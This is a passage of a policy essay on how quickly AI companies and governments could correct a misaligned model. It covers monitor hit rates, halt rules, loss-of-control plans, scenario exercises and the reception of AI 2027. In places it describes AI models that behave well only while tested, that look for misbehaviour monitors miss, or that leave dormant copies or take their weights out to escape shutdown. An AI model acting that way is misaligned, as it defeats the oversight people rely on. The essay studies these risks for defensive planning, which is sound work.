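Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitors on ordinary work and having people check the alerts. The hit rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the misbehaviour the monitors missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Such tests give a hit rate for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, but a model like Agent-4 would look for other kinds.

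OpenAI's system has four automated layers before a person responds, beginning with probes of the model's internal activity. Using several layers can reduce false alarms to a manageable number, but the system then misses more real cases. As an invented example, suppose each layer passes on 90% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones it receives. Out of a million harmless sessions, the first layer alone would send 100,000 to a person, while all four together would send 100. But only about 66% of the real cases would get through all four.

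OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the limits of each. It also discusses whether models detect that they are being tested. A model that does can behave well until the test ends, so its results may look better than its behaviour in real use.

Anthropic sounded more confident in August. It argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The two companies may have different models, monitors or ideas of what requires a pause. Outsiders would need both companies' hit rates and false-alarm rates to tell which.

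The threshold depends on what leaders are willing to risk, so no measurement can settle it, but leaders can write it down in advance. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes reversing the burden of proof by requiring a company to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, though OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Under a strict version of this rule, ambiguous evidence like the September memo about Agent-4 could lead to a halt by default.

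Other disputes about the correction window break down in the same way.

| Crux | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Would anyone notice the fault? | Tests with faults that researchers plant on purpose; audits of past activity |
| Would leaders stop a model on ambiguous evidence? | Written halt rules; records of real pauses; rehearsals with the actual executives |
| How long does a full stop take? | Unannounced drills on working systems, including some in which the automatic stop fails |
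| How long does a repair take, and does it last? | Attempts to retrain deliberately misaligned models; repair times from real incidents |
| Could the model have left a copy elsewhere? | Security tests of whether a model can get its weights out; network logs |
| How soon would a rival catch up? | Gaps between comparable releases; measurements of how much AI speeds up research |

A company could run a shutdown drill next week. The questions about copies and rivals, which affect how long people have to correct mistakes, are harder to answer because security tests use today's models and rivals keep their progress secret. A game also reveals only the deciding questions that its script leaves open. If the designers assume that the AI stays in one company's data centres, players have no reason to argue about copies.

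### Testing a policy by writing its story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* similarly proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, they should ask what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their incentives. The project thinks many proposals for managing very advanced AI would fail this test.

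Its most convincing example comes from the process of writing it. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do now. The point holds even if the rest of the story is unlikely, because any such treaty would need a way to catch cheating.

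Some of the other examples are goals that nobody has thought through. The writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead if it won a race to AGI. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China or just enjoy the economic growth, and the goal of winning doesn't determine which. Legal liability fails for a different reason. In the autumn of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between running a suspect model and losing its lead to DeepCent, and the prospect of a lawsuit has little bearing on that choice. The project accepts that people who favour liability may be thinking of other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, where liability could do more good.

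The same test works for a rule about correction. Suppose a law requires any company that finds strong evidence of misalignment to pause for 90 days. The company then has a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. A rival two months behind may catch up around day 60, and the repair may be unfinished on day 90. Even without a forecast, lawmakers would therefore want to add outside inspection of the monitors, a provision for rivals, and a condition for restarting that doesn't depend on elapsed time.

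A policy that passes the test may still be bad, because a determined writer can usually find some story in which it works. AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which helps the client reject unrealistic plans but isn't enough to win the contract. The project also warns that writers may become overconfident or attached to one version of the future, and that readers can't tell which details matter. It suggests testing a policy meant as a small improvement by looking for a story in which that policy makes the difference, then asking how contrived the story had to be.

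One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim. AI Futures Project replied that a plan that depends on a major actor defying its incentives may still work, but needs an argument that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce. Anyone planning a correction in which "the company stops the model" should therefore specify who gives the order and who could overrule it.

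### Whether exercises improve performance

Health services have studied the value of practice more than the organisers of AI games have. In *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues (2020) reviewed 62 evaluations of courses, training and exercises, and recorded what each examined, which was sometimes more than one thing.

| What the evaluators examined | Number of evaluations |
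|---|---|
| Participants' reactions, such as satisfaction | 45 |
| Knowledge, skills or attitudes | 45 |
| Changes in how individuals worked | 9 |
| Changes in the organisation, such as its plans or procedures | 4 |

Participants often report high satisfaction with exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes pandemic tabletops in which more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would respond better to a real pandemic. Most public evidence about AI games also consists of participants' own reports, including Adler's account of how a game changed his view of AI risk.

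A 2017 review by Skryabina et al. found that participants came away from exercises with a better understanding of their own roles and those of their partners. It is unclear whether this understanding lasts. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans, but those gaps still have to be fixed, and health services keep finding the same ones in exercise after exercise.

There is little evidence from real emergencies about how well exercises prepare people. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an underdeveloped area of research. Of the 15 studies it reviewed on exercise design, only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that the methods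 for assessing exercises, apart from video recording, are largely untested. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) linked frequent exercises to better preparedness, but this may be because well-run organisations hold more exercises.

### What happened in Manchester

In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises to try out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, and a terrorist attack tested that preparation two months later. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time through a simulated bombing and shooting at the airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

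Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94. Of 18 comparisons between the groups, only the one about personal training showed a clear difference.

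The survey may understate the benefit, because people who had practised helped colleagues who hadn't, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The interviews are more informative. The casualty plan was still unfinished in May, and one responder said managers would not have used it that night without the confidence they gained from Socrates. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone around. Another responder kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because of something learned in the exercise.

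Accounts of specific decisions like these are better evidence than a general feeling of readiness, but Skryabina and colleagues overstate their evidence by calling it strong and objective. Their respondents were volunteers judging their own work, often months later, and the study made no comparison with a similar city that had held no exercises.

The type of exercise may matter. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa, a tabletop exercise. The comparison is imperfect, because three of those five had also attended Socrates and Elsa was mainly for commanders. But the results suggest that AI companies should practise stopping a model on their real systems as well as talking about it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, and a tabletop discussion would probably not have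 revealed the problem.

### Plans for a loss of control

An exercise is more useful if there is a plan to practise, and since 2025 several groups have written plans for AI systems that escape human control. Stix and colleagues focus on what companies and governments can limit today. They recommend giving a system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. The limits can lengthen the correction window, because an agent without internet access will have more trouble copying itself elsewhere. The emergency plans shorten the response time.

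*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers how to respond when people have lost control of AI but could still regain it, though with heavy losses. It distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases where an AI is deliberately working against people. For accidents, it proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which people can install now and reset quickly. Against a hostile AI, officials would escalate from isolating particular systems to cutting off networks and, at the extreme, shutting down power. They would have to keep these restrictions in place until they had removed the threat, because a contained AI might have left dormant copies that would start up again.

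Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders would be more willing to order an emergency shutdown if food and medical supplies could withstand it. If so, work on warehouses and backup generators could reduce the time people take to decide what to do about an AI.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, discovering what had happened was the slowest step before the agents stopped. Choosing between a circuit-breaker and escalation also requires some idea of whether the AI is resisting, and people may disagree about that. Since the circuit-breaker is easy to reset, a company could reasonably use it first and argue afterwards.

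Mengesha and colleagues use capability-based planning, a method already common in defence and homeland security that starts from what a government has to be able to do. They build scenarios by combining three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios for each of four kinds of threat. For each scenario, they ask whether a given capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would do. Asking whether the government could use a capability in time is a rough way of comparing response time with the correction window, although the scenario's author still supplies the window.

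The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, so they don't put much weight on the results. But the finding that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, deserves a follow-up. If each of the 12 had an independent 95% chance of working, all of them would work only 54% of the time. Perfecting one would raise that to just 57%, so a government would have to improve nearly all of them.

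Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI qualified in 32%. Officials who practise only coordination could therefore be well organised but unable to stop a crisis.

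### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too, but outsiders know little about them. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely case was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

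The planning Curi describes includes worst-case scenarios but deals mainly with the political aftermath, especially educating members of Congress before they respond. This may help a company survive a crisis without helping it correct a model. The companies may well rehearse corrections separately. If they published how long their executives took to order a halt in a drill, and whether the halt worked, outsiders could compare the results with the months in the scenarios.

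### Practising for the wrong crisis

Rehearsal can also do harm, because it may prepare people for a crisis that never comes. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of those scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list. Similarly, an AI executive who has rehearsed for a blackout might not recognise a memo about odd test results as the start of an emergency.

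Exercises can also teach people to respond at the wrong speed. Tabletop exercises usually compress time and put participants under little pressure. A board that has practised with turns that each represent a month may get used to waiting for its next meeting. A board that loses every game in the first hour may begin to stop models at the slightest alarm, until staff no longer take alarms seriously.

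Organisers can reduce the danger by varying the crisis. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers British officials five futures, built from different combinations of six major uncertainties. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can try the same policy in each. But this prepares officials only for variations that the designers thought of. For example, if people can find the computers running the AI in all five futures, officials won't practise for a case where they can't.

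It also helps to practise responses that are useful whatever the cause. The Manchester exercises involved a bombing and gunmen at an airport, while the real attack was a single bomber at a concert. The plan still worked, because in either case hospitals need to know how many patients are coming. An AI company will need a person with the authority to order a halt, a tested way to carry it out and a trusted older model to fall back on, whether the trouble comes from misalignment, a hacker or an ordinary bug.

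The length of the correction window can also vary between exercises. Suppose a company practises with windows of one day, three weeks and six months. If it spends ten days reviewing the evidence before stopping a model, it will fail the first exercise however well the staff perform. If it stops the model within an hour and reviews the evidence afterwards, it can act in time in all three. But every false alarm then leaves the model idle for ten days. With one false alarm a month, the model would be idle for about a third of the year, and a company with a close rival would probably abandon the rule long before the year ended.

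## Influence on the policy debate and how it has been judged

Most officials and executives will come across scenario exercises in an article, an interview or a hearing, if at all, and few will ever rehearse a halt or play a game about Agent-4. The reception of *AI 2027* gives some idea of what happens when people learn about an exercise secondhand.

"Influence" can mean four things. Attention means people read a scenario or watch an interview about it. Citation means they refer to it, for example in a speech, report or bill. A changed belief is a view that someone would not have held without the scenario, and a changed decision is an action that someone would not have taken without it.

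A scenario exercise can attract attention without being cited, be cited without changing beliefs, and change beliefs without changing decisions. A senator might quote *AI 2027* in support of a bill drafted the year before, because voters have heard of the story. An executive might rewrite a company's halt rule after a game and never mention the game in public. Attention and citation leave records that anyone can count. Showing that an exercise changed a belief or decision also requires some idea of what the person would have thought or done otherwise, so the evidence for such changes is much thinner.

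### How far AI 2027 travelled

In its review of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 views of one interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In their introduction to a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox put the number of readers in the millions. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

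Many of those visitors probably closed the page after a few paragraphs, but games still reach far fewer people. According to a resource page from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the project has run its tabletop exercise for more than 200 people, including policymakers. That is about one player for every 5,000 early visitors to the website, although a player spends four hours on the subject and may work in government.

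The best-known endorsement came from Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, whose recommendation appears at the top of *AI 2027*. Bengio "highly" recommended reading it, adding that nobody has a crystal ball but that such work can help people notice important questions. This doesn't commit Bengio to predicting superhuman AI in 2027 or a two-month correction window. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms also reports telling lots of people to read the scenario, but thinks that the slowdown ending, in which the correction succeeds, contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

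### The vice president's answer

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later the podcast carried an interview with US Vice President JD Vance, who volunteered that he had read Kokotajlo's paper but hadn't listened to the earlier episode.

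Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He said that if the US paused, China might not, and Americans could then end up enslaved to AI under Chinese influence.

*AI 2027* reached Vice President Vance, who cited it in an interview but not in an official document. It is much less clear that the scenario changed his mind. In February 2025, before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He sounded more open when he told Douthat he was unsure about a pause, but Douthat had asked about an emergency, which the speech did not address. Washington was also worried about Chinese AI long before the scenario was published in April 2025. In July the administration released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*,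 and it would probably have produced that kind of plan without *AI 2027*.

Whatever caused it, Vance's answer matters for the correction window because a senior member of the government that might have to order a halt did not know whether the government could do so. If officials still don't know when a real case arises, they will use up some of the available time finding out.

### Hearings, bills and official scenarios

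Twelve weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, lawmakers showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The hearing record gives little support for crediting the scenario with that change.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi used *The Matrix* to explain the danger. According to the transcript from US Congress (2025), he played a clip of the last humans fighting a rogue AI army, told the committee that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and called the "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call. The written testimony of one witness, Beall (2025), mentions no scenario or game. Beall distinguishes a commercial race with China, which America can win, from a race to superintelligence that "cannot be won – only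 survived", and suggests that a treaty might be possible if both sides could verify it. *AI 2027* contains similar ideas, but people had been discussing them for years, so the resemblance doesn't show where Beall got them.

Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Transformer quotes him as calling this "just common sense". He did not connect the bill to *AI 2027* or to a tabletop game in those remarks.

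The British government has gone further and published its own scenarios. GO-Science released *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, but the report's method dates from a set of scenarios published in 2023, two years before *AI 2027*. The report is good evidence that a government finds scenarios useful, though it does not show whether any policy changed as a result.

The clearest documented influence is on a small decision outside government. Scott Alexander, who runs a grants programme through the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team produces AI scenarios and explains them to European policymakers. According to the announcement, which appears in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI Futures Project*, the reception of *AI 2027* in the United States had encouraged the grant. No law has a similar stated link to a scenario. However, Alexander had rewritten *AI 2027* for publication,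 so the grant is partly a case of a scenario influencing one of its own authors.

Anyone can trace the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's list of national capabilities to its planning scenarios. Nobody has published a similar record connecting an AI scenario to a rule about halting a model, although officials who have played RAND's games may have acted on them without saying so.

### Making a neglected risk easier to discuss

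The main argument for vivid scenarios is that people find it hard to discuss a danger they can't picture. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and that people who come to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer idea of the threat than those who arrive by other routes. He also thought many readers had improved their views by taking the possibility of rapid AI progress seriously.

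Kokotajlo gave a more specific example in an interview for the Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). He and Lifland had run workshops in which people spent a couple of hours writing down how they expected AI to develop. Several described the advances they expected over the next few years, then left a 15-year gap before superintelligence. After looking at what they had written, they decided the gap was too long and shortened their forecasts.

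Those people changed their beliefs, if Kokotajlo remembers the sessions correctly. Their new forecasts may not have been better, because imagining an outcome in detail can make it seem more likely without any new evidence. A fair test would compare participants' forecasts before and after the exercise with those of people who spent the same two hours reading about AI.

The organisers also learned from their own exercises. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction* (Sun, 2025), Kokotajlo described a war game in which players had their AIs build working lie detectors. Leaders of two countries could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, so agreements that had looked impossible became credible. The President in the game also used the machines to test officials for loyalty. Several failed, and a coup and a countercoup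 followed. None of the organisers had been thinking about lie detectors before the game. A diplomat can now ask how such a device would affect a treaty on AI without treating the game as a prediction.

The public discussion of AI 2027 was less useful than its authors had hoped. A prize competition for alternative scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered poor. Lifland was disappointed that so little good work built on the story, and thought the title had helped to fix people's attention on the year. That focus is unfortunate for anyone interested in correction, because debating whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2032 doesn't address whether a company could stop Agent-4 in either year.

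In an alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the takeoff into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project accepted that at least one such shock would probably happen, although each was too unlikely on its own to include in its own scenario.

### Fiction, or a pitch to investors

Sun summarises several other critics who object to the form itself. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that *AI 2027* obscures people's power to change course and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Ben Recht thinks such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy, because forecasters frame them to advance their own goals. Sun doubts many of the predictions but values the format, and points out that anyone who puts dates on predictions risks public embarrassment.

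When asked whether *AI 2027* was just science fiction, Kokotajlo replied that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas his team had tried to guess what would happen. Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, but the events remained the team's best guess. This is a fair account of the team's intentions, but it also shows why popularity is poor evidence of accuracy, since better prose can double the number of people who finish a story without making its events more likely. Lifland thinks Alexander was probably a very large contributor to the scenario's success.

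The blogger SE Gyges made a harsher criticism in August 2025, arguing that *AI 2027* amounts to an investor pitch for OpenAI. Gyges reckoned that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and could justify its spending only if future research paid off enormously. In the scenario, the research does pay off, and OpenBrain, which Gyges takes to be a thinly disguised OpenAI, is worth $8 trillion by October 2027, while its competitors hardly matter. Gyges didn't accuse Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, of promoting the company on purpose, but suggested that he had absorbed its view of the world.

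Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In the ending his team considered more plausible, an AI company's product kills almost everyone, which would be unusual in a pitch to investors. Even if the forecast did suit somebody's interests, it could still be right.

Gyges's points about the plot are stronger. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one may or may not be, so Gyges concludes that keeping AI safe and keeping America ahead become the same goal. Gyges overlooks the committee's vote, in which the members have to risk the American lead for safety, although the slowdown ending then lets them have both safety and the lead.

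Gyges also thought the story's remedy was weak. It seems to be that executives should listen to their safety staff a little more, when the obvious alternative is not to build such a system until somebody knows how to control it. The same criticism applies to most exercises about correction windows. If a game begins with a company that already depends on a dangerous model, players will discuss how quickly to stop it and seldom whether the company should have reached that point.

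### The lack of peer review

Some critics complain that *AI 2027* never went through peer review, even though its graphs and appendices resemble those of academic research. Kokotajlo told Sun that more than 100 people commented on the draft in the largest round of feedback, and that the team then spent a couple of months working on their comments and the website. But authors who choose their own readers can ignore their comments, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish.

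The comments apparently missed faults in the timelines forecast. Outsiders found them only after publication, starting with a reader called Peter Johnson. A good referee with access to the code might have caught them earlier. But the forecasters let anyone check the code and corrected the model in public.

Peer review would have helped much less with the plot, because a referee can test whether a formula depends on its starting value but can't know how a committee would vote on Agent-4. A journal's approval might even have done harm by making the two months look like a research finding.

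### Whether a story about a race encourages racing

Kokotajlo told Sun he worries that AI companies will put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, then use the money to develop AI faster. He also expects them to cite it when they cut corners on safety, with the excuse "But China!" He takes this criticism more seriously than the others, and said it keeps him up at night a bit.

Kokotajlo gave two replies. He said the companies are looking for reasons to do what they already want to do, and would find others if the scenario didn't exist. He also said people need to know where AI is heading if they are to change direction, and compared staying silent to seeing a bus drive towards a cliff and telling nobody in case the driver accelerates.

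The first reply seems mostly right about the companies, which were raising money and warning about China before 2025. It is less convincing about governments, whose views on superintelligence were still forming. Vance had read *AI 2027*, in which both sides build misaligned AI and racing leads to disaster, yet his first thought about a pause was that China might not join it. He might have said the same without reading it. But if *AI 2027* was meant to teach politicians that winning the race doesn't help when nobody controls the winning AI, his answer suggests that readers can easily miss that lesson.

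At the hearing, too, Krishnamoorthi used a film about machines that no human controls to warn about China. He also said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. Rivalry with China was already familiar to everyone in the room, so connecting it to the newer fear of uncontrolled AI made that fear easier to explain.

*AI 2027* addresses the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies in a footnote. It acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation to bring about what they predict, but says it is "emphatically" not doing this and expresses the hope that the events it describes never happen. The main text adds that the scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, which covers both endings. These statements establish the intent behind the scenario, but they can't control how a chief executive uses it.

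The project's later work may make the distinction harder to maintain. *AI 2040* describes what its writers want governments to do, including a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Lifland agreed with the AXRP host's suggestion that it would be "wishcasting" about governments and forecasting about the technology. This mix is acceptable if readers know which parts are forecasts.

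### Institutions and the pace of change

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Anton Leicht objected that companies, customers and the public would slow AI down as it became more important. He expected start-ups to become cautious service providers, customers to use computing power that research needs, and the public to push back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real, but replied that the takeoff in its scenario lasts only about a year and happens mostly out of public view, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. Leicht doubted that demonstrations would be enough, because he thought ever larger investments would need successful products to justify them.

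The two sides disagree partly because one is describing the wider economy and the other a single AI company. Hospitals and law firms may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but that would not delay Agent-5 if one company could build it in eight weeks with computers it already owned. Slow adoption would lengthen the correction window only if it also slowed research, for instance by cutting off funding, or if the point of no return came after AI had spread through the economy.

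Institutions affect response time however fast research moves. Someone needs the authority to stop a model, and backup systems need to keep essential services running afterwards. A government can work on both without deciding whether Leicht or the AI Futures Project is right about the speed of research.

### Proud Prophet

The wargame most often credited with changing policy is Proud Prophet, which the US military held in June 1983. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. The players, who included Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, used real American war plans.

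In Bracken's account, a simulated conflict with the Soviet Union went badly for NATO, which then used a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet players saw this as an attack on their country and replied with a massive strike. The first exchanges killed about half a billion people, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and hunger. Bracken writes that the result discredited several ideas then popular in Washington, including limited nuclear war, and that officials toned down their talk about fighting one.

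The story is plausible, because the people who would have had to carry out the plans watched them fail. No AI exercise is known to have involved officials so directly responsible for the decision it rehearsed. But a participant's book, written almost 30 years later, is weak evidence about why a government changed its mind, and the official report on the game has been released only with large parts blacked out. Other events at about the same time may also have contributed to the change.

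| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1982 | President Reagan says in a radio address that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one |
| June 1983 | Proud Prophet |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and writes in his diary that it left him greatly depressed |
| November 1983 | NATO holds an exercise, Able Archer, that may have alarmed Soviet leaders; Reagan receives a sobering briefing on the US nuclear war plan |
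| January 1984 | Reagan gives a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |

Reagan had stated the main lesson of Proud Prophet more than a year before the game took place. The softer language of 1984 could have come from the game, the film, Able Archer, the briefing or the approaching election, and probably had several causes. But Reagan's formal nuclear guidance of 1981, which called for the ability to prevail in a long nuclear war, remained in force until President Clinton replaced it in 1997.

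It is reasonable to believe that Proud Prophet made some senior people less confident in limited nuclear war. The claim that it changed American policy needs stronger evidence, such as an order from the summer of 1983 that cites the game as its reason.

Even proof of that would not show that the game was accurate. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since, so nobody knows whether a limited strike would have escalated as it did in the game. American officers also played the Soviet leaders, and they may have guessed wrongly how Moscow would react. A wrong guess that frightened their own government into caution might have been just as valuable as a right one.

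### When people act on a warning

A scenario's accuracy is harder to judge once people act on it. Suppose a scenario gives an unprepared company a 60% chance of failing to correct a misaligned model in time. Half of all companies read it, prepare, and reduce their risk to 20%. The overall failure rate is then 40%, and a critic might call the forecast much too pessimistic, although it was right about the companies that ignored it. Comparing the two groups would only partly solve this problem, since companies that heed warnings were probably more careful to begin with.

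Conversely, if investors read *AI 2027* and invest heavily in a race, its predictions about the race will look better than they deserve. A forecaster can reduce both problems by stating the condition a prediction depends on, for example that companies will have about eight weeks if nobody has agreed a halt rule by then. Early predictions, such as the benchmark scores for mid-2025, are less of a concern because readers had little time to affect them.

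The researcher Jan Kulveit bet the *AI 2027* team that their scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, with judges to decide in April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if *AI 2027* turns out at least as accurate and receives $100 if it doesn't, so the bet favours the team if they have more than about an 11% chance of winning. The team could lose because governments heeded the scenario's warning and changed the course of events before the judging date.
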